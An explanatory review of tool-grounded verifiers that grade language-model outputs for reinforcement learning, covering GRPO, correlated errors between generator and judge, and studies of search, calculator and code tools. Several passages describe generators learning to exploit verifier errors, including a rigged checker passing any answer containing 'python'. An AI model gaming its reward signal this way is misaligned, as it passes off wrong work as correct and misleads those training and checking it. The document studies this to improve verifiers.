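# Verifying AI Outputs with Search, Calculators, Simulators and Proof Checkers

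## What a tool-grounded verifier is and how it works

Developers improve large language models partly by grading what they write. One model, the generator, writes an answer to a prompt. A second system, the verifier, judges the answer and returns a verdict or a score. The training procedure uses this result as a reward, making the generator more likely to write answers like those that earned high rewards and less likely to write answers like the others. A verifier can be a person, a few lines of code that compare the answer with an answer key, or another language model. People are slow and expensive, and many questions have no answer key, so language models now do much of the grading.

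A tool-grounded verifier consults an external tool, such as a search engine, database, calculator, simulator or proof checker, before it judges an answer. A closed-book judge is a language model that grades using only the text in front of it and what it learned in training. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes the closed-book judge's verdict as ŷ = J(x, C), where x is the answer and C is the context supplied with it. An evidence-seeking judge works in a loop. At each step t, it takes an action, such as a search, and adds the resulting observation oₜ to its working state. It bases its verdict on the final state. Any new knowledge comes from oₜ, which can contain a fact missing from x, C and the judge's weights.

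### How a score changes the generator

A generator draws each token (a word or piece of a word) from a probability distribution, so its answers to the same question vary. Reinforcement learning uses this variation by scoring the answers and adjusting the model's weights to make the tokens of high-scoring answers more probable. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a widely used version called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. For each question, the generator writes a group of answers, and GRPO raises or lowers the probability of each one according to its "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. GRPO limits changes to the model by capping the size of each update and penalising drift from a reference model.

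With a group of eight answers and a verifier that awards 1 or 0, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), two passes and six fails give a mean reward of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. Each pass then has an advantage of about +1.73 and each fail about −0.58. If one of the passes is a false acceptance, meaning a wrong answer the verifier accepted, training reinforces it as strongly as the right one. If a right answer is falsely rejected, training discourages it along with the wrong ones. If the generator makes the same mistake in all eight answers and the verifier passes them all, every reward equals the mean and the generator learns nothing from the group. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that in GRPO an answer's advantage depends entirely on how it compares with the other answers to the same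 prompt.

### Why a closed-book judge can miss the generator's errors

A shared error occurs when the generator is wrong and the verifier accepts its answer. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, show how easily these arise. They compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on a Stanford leaderboard, looking only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong. The two models picked the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random choice among three wrong options. When the researchers then used one model's answers as the answer key, they counted a wrong answer as correct whenever that model had given the same answer.

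Using a more accurate language model as a judge, or using several models, helps less than one would hope because their errors overlap. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company had more errors in common, and that pairs of accurate models did too, even after controlling for shared companies and architectures. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that a panel of ten language-model judges provided about as much statistical information as 3.5 independent ones.

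The usual explanation for why models share errors is that they trained on similar text. If a thousand web pages repeat a wrong birthplace, two models that learned from those pages will probably both get it wrong. This explanation is plausible but hard to establish. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between two different kinds of judge. It lists shared training as a possible cause, along with overly literal reading and unstated grading conventions, but its data cannot distinguish between them. The cause matters for tool use because a search engine can supply a missing fact but will not stop a judge from reading too literally.

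### Three older pipelines

Tool-grounded rewards for factual text descend from three systems that researchers built to measure factuality, before anyone trained on the scores.

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) came first. It split a text into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and reported the share that a chosen source supports. It tested models on biographies, with Wikipedia as the source. SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (Wei and colleagues, 2024), replaced the fixed source with live searches. *HalluLens* (2025) describes it as running on GPT-3.5-turbo and Google Search. SAFE also rewrites vague claims so that they make sense alone, and filters out those it classes as irrelevant. Song, Kim and Iyyer built VeriScore in response to both (*VERISCORE*, 2024). It keeps the Google searches but extracts only verifiable claims,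 which describe a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. The design is still in use, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) measures factuality with VeriScore and GPT-5.

Min and colleagues also ran an early test of how retrieval changes a model's fact-checking. Human annotators found that 58.3 per cent of the claims in ChatGPT's biographies were supported. When ChatGPT judged the same biographies closed-book, without looking anything up, it put the figure at 90.1 per cent. With retrieved Wikipedia passages in its prompt, its estimate fell to 65.1 per cent. Closed-book ChatGPT also overestimated the biographies written by InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, at 82.1 per cent compared with the annotators' 42.5. Some overestimation could come from the judge sharing the writer's false beliefs, but a judge that accepted every claim would also overestimate, giving every text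 100 per cent. These totals are not enough to distinguish the two causes.

### One biography, step by step

Suppose a generator writes this about an invented chemist: "Odile Verstraeck was a Belgian chemist, born in Ghent in 1871. She published her first paper in 1893, at the age of 19. Her best-known dye dissolves readily in water. No experimenter of her generation was more elegant." A verifier with several tools might handle it as follows.

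| Atomic claim | Tool and call | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verstraeck was a Belgian chemist | Web search for the claim | A museum page describes a Belgian chemist of that name | Supported |
| Verstraeck was born in Ghent | Web search for the claim | The museum page gives Bruges | Contradicted |
| Verstraeck was born in 1871 | Web search for the claim | The museum page gives 1871 | Supported |
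| Verstraeck's first paper appeared in 1893 | Query to a database of publications | The earliest record is from 1893 | Supported |
| Verstraeck was 19 when it appeared | Calculator: 1893 − 1871 | 22 | Contradicted |
| Verstraeck's dye dissolves readily in water | Solubility predictor, given the dye's structure | A high predicted solubility | Supported |
| No experimenter of her generation was more elegant | None | None | Dropped as opinion |

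A language model splits four sentences into seven claims and replaces each "she" with a name, because a search for "she published her first paper in 1893" would find nothing useful. How the text is split affects the score. Song and colleagues found that SAFE extracted "Longwood House is a place" and three overlapping claims about the same museum, which gives the generator extra points for one fact. Some statements can't be split without losing meaning. For example, the claim that a karate title "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation does not follow from the claims that he won the title and that he had the reputation.

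**Choosing a tool and writing the call.** FActScore and VeriScore each send every claim to a single source, so neither has to choose a tool. VeriScore also uses the claim itself as the Google query and gets up to ten results, each with a title, snippet and link. When several tools are available, a model usually has to pick one and fill in its inputs. In the table's example, the model had to recognize that the age could be computed, then enter the right years. If it had entered 1874 as the birth year, the calculator would have returned 19 and the false claim would have passed.

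**Receiving and interpreting the result.** The tool only returns the result. A language model then has to decide what it means for the claim, and the result is often inconclusive. When Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with their search results, the evidence supported 176 claims, contradicted nine and was inconclusive for 135. VeriScore therefore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported", so most of its negative verdicts mean that the search found nothing decisive. A generator trained on these verdicts would lose reward for true but obscure statements as well as for false ones. The nine contradictions are also weak evidence about coverage, the share of wrong claims for which a tool returns potentially decisive evidence, because nobody established how many of the 144 unsupported claims were wrong.

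When reading the evidence, a judge model can also fall back on what it learned in training. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gave judges a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, with instructions to grade by the reference, then replaced the reference with a false one. On science questions with a randomly chosen substitute, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5 to 49.8 per cent, mostly because judges rejected candidates that matched the new reference. The drop nearly disappeared when the substitute matched the answer the judge would have given anyway. A verifier that overrides evidence when it conflicts with its training loses much of the benefit of searching, though resisting an absurd reference is understandable, and milder substitutes reduced accuracy less. The weakness varies greatly between models, and GPT-5 never lost more than 2.8 points.

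**Combining the verdicts.** A fixed formula usually turns the verdicts into a score. Four of Verstraeck's six checkable claims passed, a precision of 0.67. FActScore uses only precision, so a biography with one safe, true claim scores 1.0. SAFE and VeriScore therefore use F1@K, which also measures whether the answer contains enough supported claims. If S is the number of supported claims, recall is S/K, capped at 1, and the score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims in the tested models' answers in that subject area. With K at 8, the Verstraeck biography has a recall of 0.5 and a score of 0.57, while the one-claim biography drops to 0.22. However, F1@K gives models an incentive to write more, and Min and colleagues found that claims late in a biography are less accurate than early ones.

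A language model does the splitting, choosing, querying and reading, and the tool contributes one result between the last two steps. Song and colleagues paid $1,038 to grade 400 answers this way with commercial models, about $2.60 each. At that 2024 price, grading one GRPO group of 64 answers, the number *DeepSeekMath* sampled per question, would cost about $166.

### What each kind of tool guarantees

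Calculators and proof checkers give exact answers to exact questions. A calculator subtracting 1871 from 1893 returns 22, and misleading text on the web can't change that. A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a proof, written in a formal language, follows from stated rules. If the proof passes, the formal statement holds under those rules. Both guarantees cover only the question as entered. The subtraction shows that Verstraeck's birth year, publication year and age cannot all be right, but it doesn't show which is wrong. If she was born in 1874, the age is correct and the birth year is the mistake. With a proof checker, errors can enter during formalisation, the translation of an ordinary sentence into the formal language. If a model mistranslates the claim, the checker may certify something that nobody asserted.

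Search engines and databases return what someone recorded, which may be wrong. Min and colleagues accordingly define FActScore as a measure of whether a given source supports each claim, rather than whether the claim is true in general. It assumes that support is beyond dispute, that every claim counts equally and that the source does not contradict itself. The last assumption can fail even for Wikipedia biographies. In a sample of 30 unsupported claims from Perplexity, a search-based assistant, one traced back to a Wikipedia article that contradicted itself about a film producer's awards. Seven more were errors that could be detected only by reading the whole page, often because the page didn't mention something it would have included if the claim were true. Such an omission is weak evidence of an error when the source is very short, such as a three-line entry on a chemist in a museum catalogue.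 Relying on records can also bring back errors shared by the generator and the verifier. If the generator learned the wrong birthplace from a web page and the verifier's search returns that page, the verifier will accept the error and cite the page as support.

Simulators and property predictors approximate the world. A simulator computes what should happen from equations that simplify the physics, and a property predictor is a model trained on chemists' measurements to estimate properties such as solubility. They are useful for checking a language model's output because their errors need not resemble the language model's. Unlike a search, which can return nothing, a predictor typically returns a number for any structure that fits its input format, including molecules quite unlike those it learned from. The number alone therefore does not show whether the "high predicted solubility" of Verstraeck's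 dye is a sound estimate or a guess.

### Tools in current judges

The pipelines above use tools only to fetch facts. You et al. find four roles for tools in the recent literature, and a single judge may combine several. In *knowledge expansion*, the tool fetches outside facts. In *evidence access and transformation*, it lets the judge inspect material already at hand, for instance by querying a table or cropping an image. In *operational verification*, a tool such as a solver or formal checker runs a test. In *trace-based judgment*, the judge interacts with the thing under test and scores what happens. Among the 34 tool-using judges whose interfaces You et al. classified, code execution and search were the most common.

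These judges also differ in when they call a tool. Some follow fixed rules, such as sending every mathematical question to a solver. Others start from the model's own knowledge and search only if the evidence seems weak. This saves money, but a judge that confidently makes the same mistake as the generator may not search, and so may miss the error. More adaptive designs use one result to choose the next call, or run tests to produce new evidence. Each added decision can also go wrong, and most of the failures the survey lists come from how the model uses the tool, such as planning to check the wrong claim, retrieving weak evidence or misreading a result.

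It is unsettled whether tools and explicit checking procedures improve a judge's verdicts. A survey by You and colleagues compared five judges that use them with three reasoning-based judges that do not, on benchmarks that present two answers and ask for the better one. On RM-Bench, TIR-Judge, which runs code while it judges, scored 83.7 per cent, against 73.9 for the best judge without such checks, but the other four judges that use them scored between 50.2 and 66.9. On JudgeBench, even TIR-Judge scored a point below the best judge without them. The judges use different underlying models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the tools, and the survey cautions that fixed pairs of answers only partly capture the value of seeking evidence.

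## How shared errors are measured and what a tool could remove

Most comparisons of judges rely on benchmark accuracy, which does not show whether a verifier makes mistakes on the same outputs as the generator. Two verifiers can both be right 80 per cent of the time while one passes more than three times as many of the generator's errors as the other.

### The probability that both err

Let a be the share of outputs that the generator gets wrong, and b the share of verdicts that the verifier gets wrong. If the two kinds of mistake are independent, both models err with probability ab. Otherwise the calculation needs φ, the correlation between two variables that each equal 1 for an error and 0 for a success. The covariance of these variables is P(both err) − ab, and φ is the covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. Rearranging gives

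P(both err) = ab + φ√(a(1−a)b(1−b)).

With a = b = 0.2, the square root is 0.16, and the results are as follows.

| φ | Both err | Wrong outputs accepted | Right outputs rejected | Wrong share of accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 20% | 20% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 0.056 | 28% | 18% | 8% |
| 0.6 | 0.136 | 68% | 8% | 16% |

The verifier is 80 per cent accurate in every row. At φ = 0.6 it rarely rejects a right answer but passes two-thirds of the wrong ones.

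φ is awkward to compare between pairs of models, because its maximum depends on their error rates. If the generator errs 20 per cent of the time and the verifier 5 per cent, φ cannot exceed 0.46 even when every one of the verifier's mistakes is a shared error. It also can't separate common beliefs from leniency. A judge that accepts everything is wrong exactly when the generator is wrong, so its φ is 1, whatever it believes.

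### How strongly closed-book models share errors

Kim and colleagues avoid the problem of leniency by comparing models' wrong answers instead of their verdicts. This also excludes the agreement between accurate models that comes from both often being right. Besides the Stanford leaderboard, they analysed 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard whose questions mostly offer ten options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 42.3 per cent of the time on average, compared with 12.7 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Every pair agreed more often than this random baseline. Sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points to the agreement rate, and sharing a base architecture added about 8.

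The measure does not correct for tempting wrong options. Kim and colleagues note that some wrong answers are closer to the truth than others, so two models with little in common might still choose the same one. The measure also leaves out how often both models err, which a verifier's designer needs to know. Suppose a judge answers each question itself and accepts only answers that match its own. If it is wrong on 68 per cent of the questions that the generator gets wrong, and their wrong answers match 60 per cent of the time, as on the Stanford leaderboard, it falsely accepts 41 per cent of the generator's errors. If it is wrong on only 20 per cent of those questions, with the same match rate, it falsely accepts 12 per cent.

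Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that uses every question. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will, with independent errors, be both right or both wrong on 82 per cent of questions, so raw agreement makes accurate models look alike. Their measure, CAPA, is

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

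Observed agreement is the chance that the two models pick the same option when each draws from its own probabilities. Expected agreement is the agreement that two independent models as accurate as these would reach if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. CAPA therefore corrects for accuracy, as φ does, but it also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

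Goel and colleagues then had nine closed-book judges mark other models' free-text answers to 8,707 exam-style questions. Judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. Some of the higher marks were deserved, since the judges were fairly capable and the models most like them tended to be capable too. With accuracy held constant, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and remained statistically significant for all nine judges. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 per cent of answers as correct for Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67 per cent for Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice version, with 51 per cent against 41 per cent.

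These findings are correlations, and they come from models from 2024. Goel and colleagues point out that proving similarity causes the generous marks would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it worse, which nobody knows how to do. "The same mistake" is also easy to define when models choose from a list of answers, but a biography of an obscure chemist has no such list.

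In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring shared errors in verification. They asked six open-weight vision-language models questions about medical images, then showed each model its own answer in a fresh context and asked whether it was correct. The models accepted 71.0 per cent of their wrong answers. The study's averages imply a φ of roughly 0.5, but lenient judging could account for much of that.

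To isolate the effect of a model judging itself, Jin and colleagues had all six models judge 20,394 wrong answers from all six generators, without telling them which model wrote each answer. They fitted a regression that controlled for how lenient each verifier is, how persuasive each generator's errors are, and which dataset and question the answer came from. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the verifier had written the error itself. At these ratios, a verifier that accepts 60 per cent of other models' errors on a given set of questions would accept about 78 to 93 per cent of its own.

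A model might favour its own answers whether or not they are right, which would be self-preference rather than a shared blind spot. Jin and colleagues tested for this with 1,200 answers, half of them correct. The models favoured their own correct answers, but on average they favoured their own wrong answers by 7 points more (95 per cent interval 2 to 12). This difference varied a lot between models. For MedGemma, which had the highest odds ratio, it was about −1 point (interval −14 to 12), so its result might be ordinary self-preference.

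Hiding a model's earlier attempt from it did not help much. When the same model solved the problem again, it repeated the error or gave a compatible one 79 per cent of the time.

### What a tool changes

Take a closed-book verifier that accepts 70 per cent of wrong claims, close to the rate Jin and colleagues measured, and give it a search engine. Suppose the search returns evidence that could settle the matter for 70 per cent of wrong claims, and the verifier misreads that evidence 5 per cent of the time and accepts the claim. For the other 30 per cent it falls back on memory and accepts 70 per cent, as before. Its false acceptance rate is then

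0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.035 + 0.21 = 0.245.

The tool removed about two-thirds of the false acceptances. Of the remaining 0.245, 0.21 comes from claims for which the search found nothing decisive, so reading the search results perfectly would only lower the total to 0.21.

When a verifier is used to give rewards, the important figure is the share of accepted claims that are wrong. If 40 per cent of the generator's claims are wrong and the verifier accepts 90 per cent of the true ones, then out of every 100 claims the closed-book verifier accepts 28 wrong ones and 54 true ones, so 34 per cent of what it rewards is wrong. With the search engine, this share falls to 15 per cent. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

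| Verifier | False acceptance | Wrong share of accepted claims |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 0.70 | 34% |
| Search, as above | 0.245 | 15% |
| No misreading | 0.21 | 13% |
| 20% misreading | 0.35 | 21% |
| 90% coverage | 0.115 | 8% |
| Accepts 90% of uncovered wrong claims | 0.305 | 18% |
| Rejects every uncovered claim | 0.035 | 4% |

The last row looks best because it leaves out the true claims rejected when search can't settle them. If search also fails to settle 30 per cent of the true claims, a verifier that rejects every unsettled claim accepts only 63 per cent of true claims instead of 90. VeriScore makes this tradeoff by treating inconclusive evidence as a failure.

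Coverage is the most important input and the least known, and the VeriScore annotations don't establish it. The 70 per cent acceptance rate is based on a measurement, but one taken on medical images and over all wrong answers. The rate may differ for wrong claims that a search can't settle. These may concern obscure matters on which the verifier favours no answer, or popular misconceptions that it strongly favours.

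The 5 per cent misreading rate may be too low, at least for small models. In a side experiment, Jin and colleagues asked five verifiers questions such as whether a marked region lay left or right of an image's centre. Some runs supplied the exact coordinate that settles the question. With it, only 60 per cent of the readable verdicts were right, compared with 55 per cent when the models got no coordinate. A true but irrelevant coordinate did not help at all, so coverage should count only evidence that bears on the claim. The assumed 90 per cent acceptance of true claims is also slightly high, since the study's averages imply 80 to 88 per cent, depending on the dataset.

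The calculation also assumes that a failed search does no harm. But a search can return a source that repeats the generator's error, as machine-written pages may, and this can raise the chance of acceptance from 70 per cent to nearly 100 per cent. If this happened for a third of the uncovered claims, false acceptance would rise from 0.245 to 0.275.

Running the verifier several times and accepting only unanimous passes is a poor substitute for better coverage. Han (2026) explains why in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*. Suppose half of all answers are wrong and a verifier accepts 30 per cent of the wrong ones. After five independent checks, 0.2 per cent of the surviving answers would be wrong. If two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3, this rises to 4.7 per cent, because wrong answers that pass the early checks are more likely to pass the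 later ones. Han tested this only on synthetic data, but the same reasoning applies to search. If the verifier always accepts the same 70 per cent of uncovered errors, then 21 per cent of wrong claims survive any number of repetitions.

### Why training concentrates on the errors that remain

In the example, uncovered claims make up 30 per cent of all wrong claims but 86 per cent of the wrong claims that the verifier accepts. Training then teaches the generator to produce more of what the verifier accepted. A crude version of this training multiplies the probability of each kind of claim by its acceptance rate, then rescales the results to total 1.

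| | True | Wrong, covered | Wrong, uncovered | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 28% | 12% | 0.245 |
| After one round | 85% | 2% | 13% | 0.61 |
| After two rounds | 89% | 0.1% | 11% | 0.69 |

As the generator improves, the unchanged verifier goes from catching three-quarters of the generator's errors to catching less than a third. Someone who measured the verifier's false acceptance rate before training and relied on it afterwards would badly underestimate how many of the remaining errors get through. The calculation also assumes that the generator's subject matter stays the same. A real generator could drift towards obscure topics, where a wrong guess is rewarded 70 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent.

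In this example the uncovered errors eventually shrink, because they pass less often than true claims. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this for an idealised model of GRPO. The outcome depends on J, the acceptance rate for right answers minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones. When J is positive, wrong answers die out. When it is zero, training drifts, and when it is negative, wrong answers take over. The difference in average advantage between right and wrong answers is J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, so a noisy verifier mostly slows learning down. In the running example, the search engine raises J from 0.2 to 0.655, and learning starts about 2.6 times as fast. Rad and colleagues saw the predicted change of direction at J = 0 when they trained a small model on Python problems with artificially corrupted rewards. For the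 self-checking models of Jin and colleagues, J is close to zero, averaging between 0.04 and 0.19 depending on the dataset.

The proof gives every wrong answer the same chance of acceptance, but a verifier is more likely to accept shared errors than other errors. Suppose 1 per cent of the generator's claims repeat a misconception that the sources also contain, and the verifier accepts these claims 95 per cent of the time. They hardly affect the overall J. But the verifier accepts them more often than it accepts true claims, so under the multiplication rule they would become as common as true claims after about 76 rounds.

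Gupta and Joshi (2026) conclude from 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* that how often a verifier errs matters less than whether the generator can learn to trigger its errors. In one of those studies, Egashira and colleagues rigged an arithmetic checker to pass any answer containing the word "python". The generator's final accuracy was 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent with an unrigged checker. When the trigger worked only half the time, the generator did not learn to exploit it.

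It is less clear whether natural errors concentrate in the same way. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier whose false acceptance rate rose from 0.32 to 0.83 as the generators it judged became stronger, but that comparison was across generators, not during training. They find it plausible that static tests understate exploitable errors, but say nobody has measured this directly in reinforcement learning. Errors may also persist without growing, because GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every answer passes. Answer matchers' errors often cluster within groups, and *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) reports a within-group correlation of 0.53 for them.

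The most direct evidence against concentration comes from program code. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment that trained three families of models against incomplete test suites. J was well above zero, and the share of false acceptances declined in one family and did not grow in the others, even in a follow-up run twice as long. But nearly half of the reward that leaked through the weak tests went to programs with real bugs, and those bugs were concentrated in tasks that an audit before training could have identified.

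## Comparisons of judges with and without tools

The most direct way to learn what a tool adds is to have a judge grade the same answers, of known quality, with and without the tool. Findeis, Weers and colleagues at Cambridge and Apple did this with web search and code execution in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025). Their judges picked the better of two answers to the same prompt, so random guessing would be right half the time.

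### Search and planted errors

The system first asks a language model a few questions about each answer, such as whether the text might benefit from running code. The replies determine which of three tools will run: a fact checker, a code runner or a mathematics checker. The fact checker works like SAFE but keeps the claims that SAFE would discard as irrelevant. By default, it runs up to three searches per claim. The model then receives the prompt, both answers and all the tool results, and picks the better answer. If no tool looks useful, the system uses the baseline, an ordinary closed-book judge.

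To test the fact checker, Findeis and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write two answers to each of 100 factual prompts. They inserted one to three wrong names, numbers or dates by hand into one answer in each pair, and corrected any obvious mistakes in the other. In one pair, about the Leaning Tower of Pisa, one answer gives the tower nine storeys and the other eight.

GPT-4o with a short prompt asking for the better text chose correctly in 63 per cent of pairs, and with the tools it reached 81 per cent, a gain of 18 points. Without tools, it gained 15 points, reaching 78 per cent, when it used the longer prompt from ArenaHard, a published judge that writes its own answer before comparing the two texts. Adding the tools to ArenaHard raised its score only to 80 per cent.

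Neither comparison isolates the effect of the search results. The tool system fell back on the baseline for only 2.2 per cent of these pairs and used its own final prompt for the rest. The scores of 81 and 80 therefore come from almost the same system, and the rise from 63 combines the effects of searching and new instructions. The sample is also only 100 pairs, which gives a score near 80 per cent a standard error of about four points, so the two-point gain over ArenaHard could easily be chance.

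In a side experiment that came closer to isolating the effect of the tools, Findeis and colleagues kept the two GPT-4o prompts and turned on web search and code execution through OpenAI's standard interface. Agreement did not improve notably on any dataset. With the ArenaHard prompt, GPT-4o often ignored the required output format, which left many verdicts unreadable. At least for this model, web search helped little unless a program made the model check the claims one at a time.

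The planted errors also differ from shared errors because a person, not GPT-4o-mini, made them by replacing something the model had written. A closed-book judge from the same developer may well have learned the original fact. A natural shared error would be harder for that judge to catch, so search could help more. But such an error may also concern an obscure matter on which a search finds nothing. The 18-point gain could therefore underestimate or overestimate the gain on natural errors.

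### Human annotators as a yardstick

Three non-expert annotators judged the same pairs. They called a tie 18 per cent of the time, and when they chose, they were right 76.8 per cent of the time on average. Their accuracy would be about 72 per cent if each tie counted as half right. Findeis and colleagues suggest that time limits and fatigue reduce human accuracy, and they cite research in which an assertive tone led annotators to misjudge how many factual errors a text contained.

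Wei and colleagues reported a similar result for SAFE, which sometimes outperformed non-expert annotators. Such a result may be due to the program's better sources rather than better judgment. If people can consult only one encyclopedia while the program searches the whole web, the program may do better because it can look in more places.

*FactAlign* (2024) provides some indirect evidence that the choice of source makes little difference. It replaced SAFE's Google searches with retrieval from Wikipedia and compared the two versions. The correlation between versions was 0.93 for the number of supported claims per answer and 0.82 for the number of unsupported claims. But these are correlations between totals. A long answer tends to contain more supported claims under either source, which raises the first figure. The two versions could also agree on how many claims are unsupported but disagree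 about which ones. And if the Wikipedia version marked exactly five more claims as unsupported in every answer, the second correlation would not change. The comparison also includes no human verdicts, so it can't show how annotators with access to Google would have done against SAFE.

### The judge's own mistakes in mathematics

The mathematics results are more relevant to shared errors. Findeis and colleagues took the 116 problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and paired each correct solution with GPT-4o's wrong one. GPT-4o then judged the pairs, so it was assessing its own mistakes. Even with a checker that ran calculations in code, it still picked the correct solution only about 56 per cent of the time, which is hard to distinguish from guessing on a sample of this size. The ArenaHard judge, which had no tools, did better than every version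 with tools.

The same tools worked much better on RewardMATH, a benchmark of 483 problems with ready-made wrong solutions. They raised the simple GPT-4o judge's score from 75.4 to 92.8 per cent and the ArenaHard judge's from 87.9 to 92.6. These problems were not selected for GPT-4o's failure to solve them. The two sets also differ in other ways, including difficulty, but the contrast is what one would expect if a calculator corrects arithmetic slips but not misunderstandings. A model that sets up the wrong sum when answering a problem may repeat the mistake when checking a solution.

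Outside the areas the tools were built for, the losses were mostly small. On chat and safety questions, agreement fell by at most about two points, largely because the system handed 73.9 per cent of these pairs to the baseline. On simple programming tasks it fell by up to nine points. Findeis and colleagues read 30 of the chat and safety failures in which the system had used a tool. In nine it picked an unsuitable one, for example by fact-checking two replies to a dangerous request when it should have preferred the refusal. The closed-book judge was also wrong in 18 of the 30, including six of those nine.

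### Themis, an early reward model with tools

The judges above use tools because a prompt tells them to. An alternative is to train the judge on examples of tool use. Li, Chai and colleagues (2023), in *Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling*, did this with Themis, a reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna. A conventional reward model reads a question and an answer and outputs a number. Themis first writes a thought about whether it needs a tool, then a call to one of seven tools, reads the result, writes a rationale, and only then outputs the number. For a pair in which the right answer scores r₁ and the wrong one r₂, the training loss is

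−log σ(r₁ − r₂),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss shrinks as the right answer pulls ahead. A second loss trains the model to reproduce the written steps, which Li and colleagues had obtained mostly from GPT-4.

One of the seven tools is a code interpreter, and accuracy on its questions rose from 88.4 to 99.5 per cent. Results for the other six were very uneven when Li and colleagues trained one model on all the data together.

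| Tool | Accuracy without tools | Accuracy with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 84.0% | 100% |
| Weather | 83.5% | 100% |
| Translator | 33.7% | 90.9% |
| Calculator | 94.2% | 98.1% |
| Wiki knowledge base | 92.6% | 93.3% |
| Google Search | 72.4% | 64.9% |

Tools that return a single definite answer helped most. Google Search, the tool most similar to how a factual reward works in practice, made the reward model worse. Li and colleagues attribute this to the training data, much of which came from Reddit and overlapped with other categories. When they trained a separate model for each tool, search raised accuracy from 65.1 to 76.1 per cent, so its effect depended on what else the model was learning.

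The scores in the left-hand column are a reason for caution about the data. A model without tools can't look up the weather in New York on a given day, yet it chose the right weather answer 83.5 per cent of the time. Season and place allow some guessing, but that score is high. Where a dataset had only correct answers, GPT-4 wrote the wrong ones, and the reward model may have learned to recognise something about how GPT-4 writes them. The translator score of 33.7 per cent also suggests this, since a model with no useful information should score about 50 per cent.

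Li and colleagues also tested whether Themis uses what the tools return. They took cases it had judged correctly and altered the tool's output, changing "sunny" to "raining" so that the formerly right answer became wrong. Themis's accuracy, measured against the altered output, fell only slightly. It followed the tool, as a tool-grounded verifier should, so a wrong tool result will usually produce a wrong reward.

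Results on new material conflict. Li and colleagues found that Themis, without further training, beat the conventional Vicuna reward model on 150 pairs of general chat answers (55.0 per cent to 35.8) and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions (36.8 per cent to 30.7). But Findeis and colleagues ran Themis on their own datasets and it scored between 48.0 and 49.5 per cent, no better than guessing. They could not tell whether the model or their setup caused the low scores. Themis's code tool also expected test cases, which the mathematics and RewardBench data did not include.

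### TIR-Judge and the limits of computation

TIR-Judge, whose benchmark scores against other judges appeared earlier, learned to use its tool by reinforcement learning instead of by copying examples. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, gave it a Python interpreter and no search engine. They trained it on about 26,000 human and synthetic preference examples with a variant of GRPO. The reward for each verdict was

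R = C × (0.1 + 0.9T),

where C is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and T is 1 only if the output is well formed and the code runs without errors in at most three calls. A correct verdict reached through broken code therefore earns a tenth of the full reward. On chat and safety prompts, any use of Python also sets T to 0, which teaches the judge to leave the tool alone where it is unlikely to help.

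The next table separately lists the results that don't involve judging programs. In all three columns, the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model chooses between two answers. The last column shows the version of TIR-Judge that was trained without examples from a stronger model.

| Type of question | No tool | Python, no training | Python, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad academic knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 73.8% | 72.0% | 76.6% |
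| Difficult science (GPQA) | 57.3% | 56.0% | 58.5% |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 80.2% | 85.2% | 94.0% |
| Checkable instructions (IFEval) | 58.4% | 60.8% | 80.8% |

On the two code benchmarks that Xu and colleagues used, adding the tool without training the model lowered accuracy by 3.5 and 5.9 points. The trained judge scored 11.0 and 8.5 points higher than the original model.

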